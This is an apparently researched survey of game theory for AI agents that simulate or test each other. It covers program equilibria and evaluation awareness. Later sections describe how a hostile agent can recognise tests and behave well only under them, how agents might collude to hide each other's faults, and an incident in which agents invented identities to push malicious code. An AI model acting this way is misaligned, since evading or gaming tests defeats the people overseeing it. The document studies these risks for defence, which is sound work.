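Suppose Bob plans to use a robot that always cooperates. He would earn more with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after a simulation, because she would expect to gain 18.8. The same reasoning takes him to 98%, then 97%, and so on. At 85%, Alice's expected gain is 2, which only just covers the simulation. But Bob can go lower still. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she can't get the money back by walking out, so she will trust any robot that offers her an expected gain. Bob can therefore lower the rate to 83.3%, which raises his own average payoff from 20 to 33.3. (Alice is then indifferent, and the paper assumes that she trusts him. If she didn't, he could raise the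 rate very slightly.)

Alice now gains nothing from trusting the robot, so she never recovers the 2 units of payoff she gave up to simulate it. A robot that cooperated more often would make simulation worthwhile, but Bob gets more from one that cooperates 83.3% of the time whenever Alice trusts him. Alice therefore doesn't simulate. Bob then does best with a robot that always defects, so in the only equilibrium Alice walks out. Reducing the payoff she gives up to simulate doesn't help, as long as she still gives up something.

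A payment partner could use the same trick. In the earlier cost example, the preparer would accept up to a 4.8% risk of harm. A partner that profited from the harm could build in a 4.7% chance of it, and the preparer would still go ahead after measuring that chance. The preparer's developer could prevent this by setting a stricter limit in advance, such as 1%, that the preparer can't relax after seeing the result, though Alice doesn't have that option in the model.

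### An option to trust a little

Alice does better if she can partially trust Bob, the robot, without Bob noticing. In the paper's example, she secretly registers her business in places with higher taxes and safer banks, which reduces both the profits and the amount Bob can steal.

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
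| **Robot defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Partial trust earns her 35*x* − 25 on average. She prefers full trust if

120*x* − 100 ≥ 35*x* − 25, or *x* ≥ 75/85,

which is about 88.2%. If a simulation showed a lower rate, she would switch to partial trust, and Bob's average payoff would fall from 29.4 to about 12. He therefore stops at 88.2%, which leaves Alice with an expected gain of 5.9, more than enough to pay for a simulation.

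If Bob always used this robot, Alice could earn the same 5.9 from partial trust without simulating. In equilibrium, he sometimes uses a robot that always defects instead. Simulating would let Alice walk out on that robot, whereas partial trust without simulating would lose her 25. If Bob uses the defecting robot with probability *d*, her two options are equally good when 25*d* = 2, so *d* is 8%. Alice simulates 31% of the time, which keeps Bob indifferent between the two robots, and otherwise trusts him partially without simulating. On average, she gains 3.4 and he gains 17.2. The same kind of equilibrium exists for any simulation cost up to about 4.8.

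Sending only small orders doesn't work as partial trust here, because the payment partner can see how large an order is. The paper proves that this kind of simulation can't make both sides better off than before if the partner sees the simulator's choice before acting. The proof assumes that the partner never picks a response when another would be better for both. Such a partner can treat the simulator badly after every choice except the one the partner wants. The partner then needs to leave the simulator only what the simulator could have secured by itself, so the simulator gains nothing from simulating. A hidden safeguard would be closer to Alice's option. For example, the preparer could secretly arrange for the bank to hold payments for a few hours. This would slow down honest business but make double payments easier to cancel.

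Partial trust can make simulation useful only if its ratio of gain to risk is better than that of full trust (here 10 to 25, compared with 20 to 100) and Bob gains enough from full trust to want to keep it.

The paper also finds that simulation can help when two players have to choose the same project before they can trust each other, but prefer different ones. The partner mostly chooses the simulator's favourite but sometimes its own, so the simulator can learn which project to join by simulating the partner.

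Finally, randomness can help a partner protect a secret. The founder with the four-letter password refused to do business with someone who could predict the password perfectly. A simulator that learns only probabilities would find every password equally likely. The paper proves that in some games of this kind, both players gain from a simulation that reveals only probabilities, but not from one that reveals everything.

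Even in these games, every equilibrium of the original game survives, including the one in which Alice walks out.

### When each agent simulates the other

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, again with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. If the players can't read each other's programs and play only once, both defect.

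A natural program would simulate the partner facing this same program, then copy what the partner does. But if both players submit this program, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither ever chooses an action. Winfield's robots avoided this regress by assuming that the other robot would go straight.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple remedy:

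1. With a small probability *e*, cooperate without looking at the partner.
2. Otherwise, simulate the partner facing this program and copy its action.

If both players use this program, each run has a probability *e* of ending the chain, so the average chain contains 1/*e* runs. With *e* at 0.05, the average is 20 runs, counting the first, and about one chain in 20 takes more than 58. The last run in every chain cooperates outright and all the others copy it, so the two programs always cooperate.

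A player could submit a different program to exploit this one. If it always defects, the copying program still cooperates with probability *e*, so the defector earns an average of

5*e* + 1(1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*.

Cooperating earns 3, so constant defection doesn't pay as long as *e* is at most 1/2.

Defecting only some of the time can be more tempting. Suppose the player's program cooperates with probability *q*. The copying program then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*, and the player's average payoff is

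1 + 4*e* + (3 − 5*e*)*q* − (1 − *e*)*q*².

This equals 3 when *q* is 1. The slope of the payoff at that point is 1 − 3*e*, so defecting occasionally raises the payoff if *e* is above 1/3. With *e* at 0.4, a program that cooperates five times out of six gets about 3.02. If *e* is at most 1/3, full cooperation is a best response. This holds for any rival program that finishes running, because only its overall probability of cooperating matters.

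A lower *e* gives more protection but requires more computation. At the average of $1.84 per run that Kapoor and Stroebl reported, a chain of 20 runs would cost about $37. With *e* at 1/4, the average chain has four runs and would cost about $7. Cooperation is still the best response, although a partner that defects anyway does more damage. AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview with Oesterheld, describes a possible shortcut. If a program recognises that its partner works in the same way, it can work out that the chain must end in cooperation and skip the simulations.

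This remedy addresses a lack of trust. It would work badly for deciding who resends a failed payment, because each agent should do the opposite of what its partner does. Suppose each one resends outright with probability 0.05, and otherwise simulates its partner and does the opposite. Its action then depends on whether the chain of simulations has an odd or even number of runs. The real agents run separate chains of different lengths, so each resends about 51% of the time, independently of the other. Both resend in 26% of cases, which is far worse than if they agreed that one of them always resends.

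### What simulating programs can achieve

Oesterheld's program may never finish when there are three players. If each run simulates both of the others with probability 1 − *e*, it starts 2 − 2*e* new runs on average. This is more than one when *e* is below 1/2, so the number of simulations tends to grow. The program also has only one action by its partner to respond to, so it can't follow a rule such as "cooperate until somebody defects, then never again".

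*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves both problems by treating the simulations as rounds of an imaginary repeated game. Each program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below *e*. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs in every earlier round, giving them the same list with some numbers removed from the start. Because the simulated programs use the same list, they all stop at the same point. The program can then base its action on a full history of the imaginary game.

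For small *e*, the average running time is still infinite because the program keeps repeating the same simulations. If it stores and reuses each result, the average becomes finite.

The outcomes these programs can sustain depend on whether the players' real programs also receive the same random list. If they do, almost any outcome the game allows can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The programs can also discourage private randomness. If a simulated program uses random numbers that the others can't access, its action appears in the history as a special symbol, and the others can punish it. Two payment companies could get a shared list from a public source of random numbers.

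Some of these outcomes cannot be reached with separate random lists. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of them hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. A pirate can submit a program that defects 75% of the time, using a random number that stays the same throughout its simulations of the game. The other two simulate this program with separate lists, so each independently sees a defection with probability 3/4. If they respond to defection by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the defector averages 10.75 pieces. The defector averages more than 10 whatever punishment the others choose, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

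Cooper and colleagues prove that no program based purely on simulation can overcome this limit in every game. Full cooperation is still possible without shared randomness in many games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoffs, whatever the others do. Exactly which outcomes simulation can support in other games is still unknown.

### Proving that the partner will cooperate

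The simplest program equilibrium uses no simulation. Each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. But one extra space in either program makes both defect. Checking the other's code for a friendly phrase is more flexible but easy to exploit. On the AXRP podcast, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament where many programs searched for particular words, and thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

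In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues developed programs that reason about each other's behaviour instead of simulating it. One such program searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two of these programs can cooperate without another regress, even though each has to prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about it. This is possible because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove that "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" for some statement *P*, it can also prove *P*.

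Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of *P*, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make *P* true. The proof system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*. The programs find that proof, and both cooperate. Real programs can only search proofs up to some length, but the result still holds if that length is large enough.

Unlike Oesterheld's program, a program of this kind doesn't need a small probability *e* of cooperating blindly, and it never cooperates with a defector, provided the proof system proves only true statements. But it must be able to prove something about its partner's behaviour. Cooper and colleagues point out that this may be difficult or impossible if the partner is a large neural network, whereas a simulator only has to run it.

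What a program does when it finds no proof also matters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it can prove defection. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. The first program never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 5, while the second cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean, a computer language for verifying proofs. A preparer that keeps sending orders unless it can prove that a new version is harmful takes a similar risk to the second program.

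*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines games between programs of different types. Suppose the preparer cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would lead its partner to cooperate. If the partner uses the simulating program, the proof is easy, because the partner either cooperates outright or copies the preparer. Two companies could therefore cooperate even if one chose proof and the other chose simulation.

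### Cooperating with similar partners

Companies may be unwilling to share their code, or unable to prove much about it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) shows that agents can still cooperate if, before acting, each learns a single number that measures roughly how different its policy is from its partner's. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might infer it from their shared origins.

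In the paper's example, cooperating gives the partner 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each agent *i* cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than a threshold *θᵢ* that its owner has chosen. The observed difference is

|*θ*₁ − *θ*₂| + *Z*,

where *Z* is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate.

Suppose one owner lowers its agent's threshold by a small amount *d* so that the agent defects more often. The observed difference rises by *d* while the threshold falls by *d*, so the agent defects with probability 2*d*, which raises its expected payoff by 2*d*. But its partner also observes the larger difference and defects with probability *d*, which lowers the first agent's expected payoff by 3*d*. Lowering the threshold therefore leaves the first agent worse off.

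With a suitable measure of difference, this method can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other could force on it. In symmetric games such as this one, a few natural conditions on the measure also ensure that the best equilibrium treats both players equally. But agents don't find such equilibria easily. When they started with random policies and were trained to respond to each other, they generally ended up defecting. They learned to cooperate partially if they first practised cooperating with copies of themselves and defecting against random policies.

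Duclaux and colleagues studied a wider range of partial information, in which each program receives probabilities for which program its partner is running. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, agents that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a possible danger because some safety methods rely on AI agents to check one another, and agents that cooperate too well might cover up each other's faults.

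### Language models that read each other's code

Until recently, research on program games was mostly about short programs written by people. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated.

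The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when they replaced all the names in the code with random strings, so it wasn't relying mainly on descriptive labels. Models were significantly less accurate when a strategy made random choices. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better, but even a model that reads code perfectly can't predict a truly random choice.

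Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Before writing a new program, an agent could read the one its opponent had used in the previous stage. The programs could also read each other's current code while they ran. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

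The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents moved towards simple programs that responded to the opponent's past moves. The agents still adapted between stages. From the second stage on, an AI judge found no link between an agent's new program and its opponent's previous one in only 9.9% of cases. But an agent that studies its opponent's last program may be preparing for one that is no longer in use. This is the same problem as the teammate delay that Chen and colleagues described.

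Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote code that seemed designed mainly to mislead, but they didn't do substantially better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost a few points to the other two types.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game about collecting coins, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. Reading each other's code therefore made cooperation possible but didn't guarantee it.

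One deceptive agent in the coin game wrote a program that simulated its opponent. For each possible move, the program predicted the reply by assuming the opponent would greedily take whatever it could, then chose the move with the best result. This avoided any regress, but the program used a simple model of the opponent rather than its actual code.

### What happens when the partner's program changes

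The next table shows how each method would respond if a partner that had been cooperating installed a new version.

| Method | New code, same behaviour | New version always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare code exactly** | Stops cooperating | Stops cooperating |
| **Simulate and copy** | Keeps cooperating | Cooperates only with probability *e* |
| **Search for a proof** | Keeps cooperating if it can still find a proof | Stops cooperating |
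| **Measure similarity** | Depends on the measure | Usually cooperates less |

Exact comparison fully protects the preparer against a changed program, but it rejects harmless changes, such as a corrected spelling mistake, along with harmful ones, such as a change that makes the partner steal. Two agents that relied on it would have to install every update at the same moment.

An agent that searches for proofs can accept many harmless edits. But if the partner replaces a short retry rule with a language model, there may no longer be a proof to find, even if the partner's behaviour stays the same. The agent would then reject a good partner, though it wouldn't lose any money to a bad one.

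An agent that bases its cooperation on similarity can penalise a partner for a change for the better. In the example with thresholds, suppose the partner raises its threshold from 1 to 1.2 while the other agent stays at 1. The partner still always cooperates, but the difference between them is now 0.2, so the other agent cooperates only 80% of the time. An agent that uses this method must either use a measure that ignores harmless differences or update its own policy to match its partner's.

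A simulating agent adjusts automatically to a change in its partner, since it runs the partner's new program each time, but small changes can still have large effects. Suppose both agents use Oesterheld's program with *e* at 0.05, and the partner's new version defects in the 5% of cases where it used to cooperate outright, while still copying the other agent the rest of the time. Some chains of simulations now end in cooperation and others in defection, depending on which program stops first, so each agent cooperates only about half the time. If the agent tested the new version against a program that always cooperates, it would see 95% cooperation. To find the problem, it has to simulate the partner facing the agent's own program.

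A more careful partner can also cause trouble. If the new version runs two separate simulations to be sure, while the preparer still runs one, the number of simulations grows by about 80% every two steps. The process may then never finish, even though neither agent intends to defect. The preparer should therefore set a limit on computing time and decide in advance what to do if it reaches it.

All four methods require the preparer to see the relevant part of the change. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, reading programs adds nothing. Two fixed programs can then sustain only outcomes in which each player's action was already a best response to the other's in the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. If the payment partner shares only its model's name and a version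 number, it can rewrite its retry rule without changing either, so the preparer can't make its own cooperation depend on that rule.

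## Partners that can tell they are being simulated

The trust game, the rule for when to simulate and the sandbox tests all depend on a partner behaving in a simulation as it would in real work. A poor replica may not behave as the real partner would, and a partner that recognises the simulation may deliberately work carefully during the test and differently afterwards.

Companies were selling machines that behaved differently when tested long before language models. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode. This can also happen without anyone intending it. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers who wanted to avoid fast replication checked for it in test episodes. The organisms evolved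 to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others. A payment company that kept revising its agent until the agent passed the preparer's tests could similarly end up with one that behaves differently outside them.

A simulation is less valuable if even some harmful versions of the partner recognise it and behave well. In the earlier payment example, with a 2% chance of harm, the simulation would no longer be worth running if more than about 53% of the harmful versions it would otherwise catch did this.

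### A thousand tests and ten thousand real orders

Kovařík and colleagues model a company that tests an AI coding assistant before using it, and the model fits the payment partner just as well. The preparer gives the new version 1,000 simulated orders, rejects it if it does any harm, and otherwise sends it 10,000 real orders. Before the tests, the preparer thinks the partner is equally likely to be honest, in which case it never does harm, or hostile, in which case it prefers to do harm once real money is involved.

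Suppose first that a hostile partner has a 1% chance of doing harm in each order, real or simulated. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so passing them all is almost conclusive evidence of honesty.

But a strategic partner can choose when to do harm. If it always recognises a test, it behaves perfectly in all 1,000 simulated orders and then does harm in all 10,000 real ones. Honest and hostile partners are both certain to pass, so passing is no evidence of the partner's intentions. It does show that the partner can handle the orders properly, which is useful if the preparer is mainly worried about incompetence.

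At the other extreme, the partner never knows whether an order is real, and it remembers nothing from one order to the next. It then has to choose a single probability *h* of doing harm and use it throughout. Suppose it gains 1 from each harmful act on a real order, and nothing from honest work or from being rejected. Its expected payoff is its chance of passing multiplied by the average number of harmful acts that follow:

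(1 − *h*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*h*.

A higher *h* means more harmful acts but a lower chance of passing. The payoff is highest when its derivative is zero, which happens when

(1 − *h*) − 1,000*h* = 0, so *h* = 1/1,001.

The partner's chance of passing is then (1,000/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the tests catch a hostile partner about 63% of the time. If it passes, the tests still limit it to doing harm in about 10,000/1,001 ≈ 10 real orders. A pass lowers the preparer's estimated probability that the partner is hostile from 50% to 27%.

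More tests reduce the damage but don't catch the partner more often. With 2,000 tests, the partner's best strategy is to do harm at a rate of 1/2,001, so a partner that passes does harm about five times. Its chance of passing is still 37%, because it does harm less often when there are more tests.

A small gain from honest work can be enough to keep the partner from doing any harm. With 1,000 tests, the partner does best by never causing harm if an honest order earns it at least 1/1,001 as much as a harmful one. In the trust game, where Bobble earned 25 by cooperating and 150 by betraying Alice, five tests would be enough, provided that the partner could not tell them from the real job.

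All of this depends on the preparer recognising harm when it occurs. Kovařík and colleagues also consider a partner that can "pretend", or serve its own interests in a way the tester can't distinguish from honest work. A hostile partner would then never be fully honest. For example, a partner that earns a fee for each retry might retry more often than necessary and still pass a test that checks only for double payments.

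### Occasional clues

A real partner probably falls somewhere between these extremes. Most orders look the same whether or not they are real, but a few contain a clue. Kovařík and colleagues study clues that show for certain whether an order is real. A hostile partner that sees such a clue behaves well if it is being tested and does harm if the order is real. Without a clue, its best choice depends on where the clues occur.

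Suppose one real order in 100 contains a clue, and no test does. If the partner behaves perfectly until it sees a clue, it is certain to pass the tests and will do harm in about 100 of the 10,000 real orders. Adding more tests won't help, because none of them will contain a clue. By the same calculation as before, waiting for a clue is the partner's best plan if clues appear in more than one real order in 1,001.

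Now suppose that nine tests in ten contain a clue, and no real order does. The partner can never be sure that an order is real, so to do harm it has to risk being caught in a test without a clue. One test in ten has no clue, so the preparer still has about 100 tests that work, and adding more tests does help. The partner does best by doing harm in about 1% of orders without a clue. It then passes 37% of the time, and when it passes, it does harm about 100 times.

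| Orders the partner can recognise | Chance of passing | Harmful acts after passing 1,000 tests | Harmful acts after passing 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 37% | 10 | 1 |
| **1 real order in 100** | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| **9 tests in 10** | 37% | 100 | 10 |
| **All** | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The preparer should therefore pay as much attention to its real orders as to its tests. Kovařík and colleagues suggest limiting real inputs to the kinds that appear in the tests. If the tests contain only small orders to a few suppliers, the first large order to a new supplier is a clue that the work is real. The preparer can add such orders to the tests or give them to a different partner.

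### Telling tests from real use when asked

Studies of language models use the term "evaluation awareness" for several things. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that these are partly related phenomena, not a single property that a model has or lacks. One model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked, but never mention it otherwise. Another may mention that it could be in a test and then carry on as usual.

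*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can tell tests from real use when asked. Twelve models were each given 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, the model answered up to five questions about where it came from. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could work badly for another.

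Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three closed-model companies, the newest model tested scored highest, so current models may do better.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so otherwise. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also depend on which model produced the real records. All the models tended to rate records of Claude's work as more realistic than those of GPT's or Gemini's, even when the judging model had rewritten the last nine messages itself.

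The scores don't measure how dangerous a hostile partner would be. In the model with clues, the partner only has to be sure that a few of the real orders are real, and it might manage that even with a modest average score.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied what makes a test recognisable. They built a simulation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a second language model plays the user and makes up the results of the agent's actions. They then collected three sets of records: real coding sessions from their institute, simulated sessions based on the same tasks, and simulated sessions in which the agent had a chance to sabotage AI safety research.

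When shown a real session and a simulated one with an ordinary task, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulated one. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models could recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the stakes were much higher than in ordinary coding. A realistic environment therefore doesn't help much if the task itself looks like a test.

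This may matter less if unusual tasks also occur in real work. A model that suspects a test whenever the stakes are high will also suspect one in real high-stakes work, so the test can still be a fair guide to how it would behave there. The preparer can simulate a slow reply from the bank without arousing suspicion because such delays are routine, but simulating an unguarded account with a million dollars in it would arouse suspicion.

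### Saying so without being asked

Souly and colleagues also counted how often models mentioned that they might be in a test when nobody had asked.

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release)** | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 26.5% | 36.3% |

When asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising some of the sabotage tests, yet it mentioned that it might be in a test about half as often. A model that mentions tests less often may therefore be just as good at recognising them. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning, so its silence is only weak evidence that it did not suspect one.

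How often a model mentions being tested is also hard to interpret without knowing how often it does so in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the two rates for Beam, a new language model. Apart from tests that tried to trick the model into breaking its rules, Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as on real prompts.

Researchers with access to a model's inner workings can look for signs that it recognises a test, even if it never says so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones better than chance in all six models it studied. In *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, 16% of tests of destructive behaviour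 and under 1% of real conversations. The preparer would need its partner's weights to make such a measurement, and even then it would learn only what the model represents internally, not how it would act.

### Noticing the clock

An agent can also realise that its surroundings are simulated without concluding that someone staged the situation. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) placed agents in a simulated company where they had to divide up work on behalf of their employees through an office chat. Two employees had privately refused to work with the same colleague. Their agents could reveal the secret, give a misleading reason, refuse to explain or give up what their employee wanted.

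Taraz and colleagues examined the reasoning of 350 agents in 70 runs. Ninety agents (26%) treated the people, the data or the whole situation as invented. Another 38 (11%) noticed only that the environment was simulated. Most of their remarks about the simulation concerned the clock, which moved forward each time an agent used a tool. One agent worked out that each check for messages took about five seconds, so it would need about 48 checks to pass four minutes. It used the clock to plan its work, as it might have used any other fact about the office.

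An automatic judge first picked out 3,768 sentences that might show awareness of a simulation, but agents treated the world as constructed in only 38% of them. In many of the others, agents were correctly describing themselves or their colleagues' agents as AI systems, so a simple count of the flagged sentences would have exaggerated the problem.

The preparer's imitation bank could easily have a similar clock, for example one that skips to the end of a timeout. The test may still be sound if the partner merely notices this, but the skipped time could cause a different problem if the partner's retry rule depends on how long it has waited.

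### Acting differently

Suspecting a test made no large difference to whether Taraz and colleagues' agents deceived others. Among the agents of the two employees with a secret, 34 of the 41 that suspected a test (83%) made false or misleading statements, compared with 66 of the 89 that showed no suspicion (74%). Most of the gap arose because two DeepSeek models suspected a test more often than the others and also deceived more often. Only 41 agents suspected a test, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

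Other experiments have found that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being in a test increased covert misbehaviour, and adding them reduced it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another experiment in which making models more or less aware of a test changed their behaviour on safety questions, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

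Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models they tested. This is encouraging, but the models could recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, and a model might commit sabotage only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real work as a test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 security exercise in which the institute gave agents open internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI is not yet certain how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

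If a preparer makes its tests and real orders look the same, a hostile partner will be more cautious, but a well-meaning one might take risks with real money because it thinks the money is imaginary. The preparer should therefore tell its partner to treat every order as real.

Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score over tests and real use can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in each. Suppose that one partner pays 1% of orders twice in both tests and real use, while another never does so in tests but pays 2% of real orders twice. If the preparer pools equal numbers of simulated and real orders, both partners have a rate of 1%. To tell them apart, it has to compare each partner's rate on simulated orders with its rate on real ones.

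### Replaying real work

Building a test from real work can make it realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. The new model identified these conversations as tests far less often than it did ordinary safety tests, and about as often as it mistook real use for a test.

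When the rate of some kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replayed conversations had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where OpenAI also had a set of difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

But one forecast for GPT-5.4 was far too low. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour called calculator hacking, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and real use, such as tools that responded differently. If the replay environment had matched perfectly, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

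The preparer can replay its own past orders in the same way, by giving the new version everything that happened up to a timeout and watching what it does next. But if the new version retries where the old one did not, the logs do not contain the bank's reply to that retry, so the preparer has to invent one. Replay also covers rare situations only as often as they occurred in the past, which is why Williams and colleagues still recommend separate tests for unusual and severe cases.

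### Real tools and better acting

Testers have to invent situations that have never occurred. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make invented situations more convincing in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. As in Souly and colleagues' study, one language model played the user and the tools. Before each action by that model, a copy of the model being tested criticised several drafts and picked the most realistic version.

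Realism was measured by asking another copy of the tested model which of two sessions, one simulated and one real, was more realistic. If the copy could not tell the difference, it would pick the simulated session half the time. The table shows how often it picked the simulated session across about 150 scenarios.

| Tested model | Ordinary simulation | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10% | 26% |
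| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 2% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 1% | 6% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 14% | 23% |

The second technique ran the tested model inside the real program that coding agents use, so its instructions and tool descriptions were genuine. In coding scenarios, this raised the figure from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Using both techniques worked better than using either alone. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 0.1% with neither technique and 9% with both.

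Even with these improvements, the models usually picked out the simulation, and not only in dramatic scenarios. When Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages, the better of the two techniques scored below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had found that older models performed close to chance on a similar comparison. The newer models may be better at spotting simulations, but the two studies used different simulations, real sessions and questions, so they don't show how fast the ability is growing.

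The revised sessions were more realistic, but they tended to drift away from what the tester wanted to examine. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge's rating of how well the sessions followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and by less for the other models. The method also used a lot of computing, roughly enough to have extended each session from 30 turns to 235 instead. Longer sessions revealed more worrying behaviour but were less realistic.

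More realistic sessions also changed what the models did. Sonnet 4.6 complied more often with harmful requests that were part of routine work, while GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps that nobody asked for. The models may have been less suspicious, but the requests had also become subtler, so it's unclear from the study which explains the changes.

Asking a copy of the tested model for advice could be risky if the partner is hostile. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of collusion, but note that their method gives the tested model some influence over its own test. The preparer should use an independent model to criticise the simulation, even though that model may miss clues that the partner would notice.

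### When one agent simulates another

These studies all tested models in environments that researchers had built, and none measured how often one agent recognises another agent's simulation. The preparer will usually have fewer real records to replay than OpenAI or AISI, and less computing power to make the simulation realistic. It may also be unable to read its partner's reasoning, in which case it can't count how often the partner suspects a test. Williams and colleagues found that an outside tester without access to private chat logs could still make informative, though weaker, forecasts from public ones. There may be no comparable public collection of records for payments between companies.

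Whether the partner can recognise a test also depends on the type of access. If the preparer sends test orders to its partner's machines, the partner's company probably knows when the test is taking place, however realistic the orders are. This is close to the case in which the partner always recognises a test. A copy that runs on the preparer's own machines has fewer clues that it is being tested, but its surroundings may be less convincing than the real bank.

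In other ways, the preparer's task is easier. A payment order is short and has a fixed format, so a simulated one can look exactly like a real one. The preparer mostly wants to know about routine events, which Souly and colleagues simulated most successfully. If a retry rule in the control code causes the double payments, it will run the same way whether or not the language model detects the simulation.

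But a dishonest company doesn't have to rely on its model to recognise a test. It can write a check for tests into the control code, as Volkswagen did with its cars. Evidence that the model is poor at spotting tests would then be no protection. If the preparer can read the code, it may find the check, and that would be a good reason to stop cooperating even if every simulation went well.

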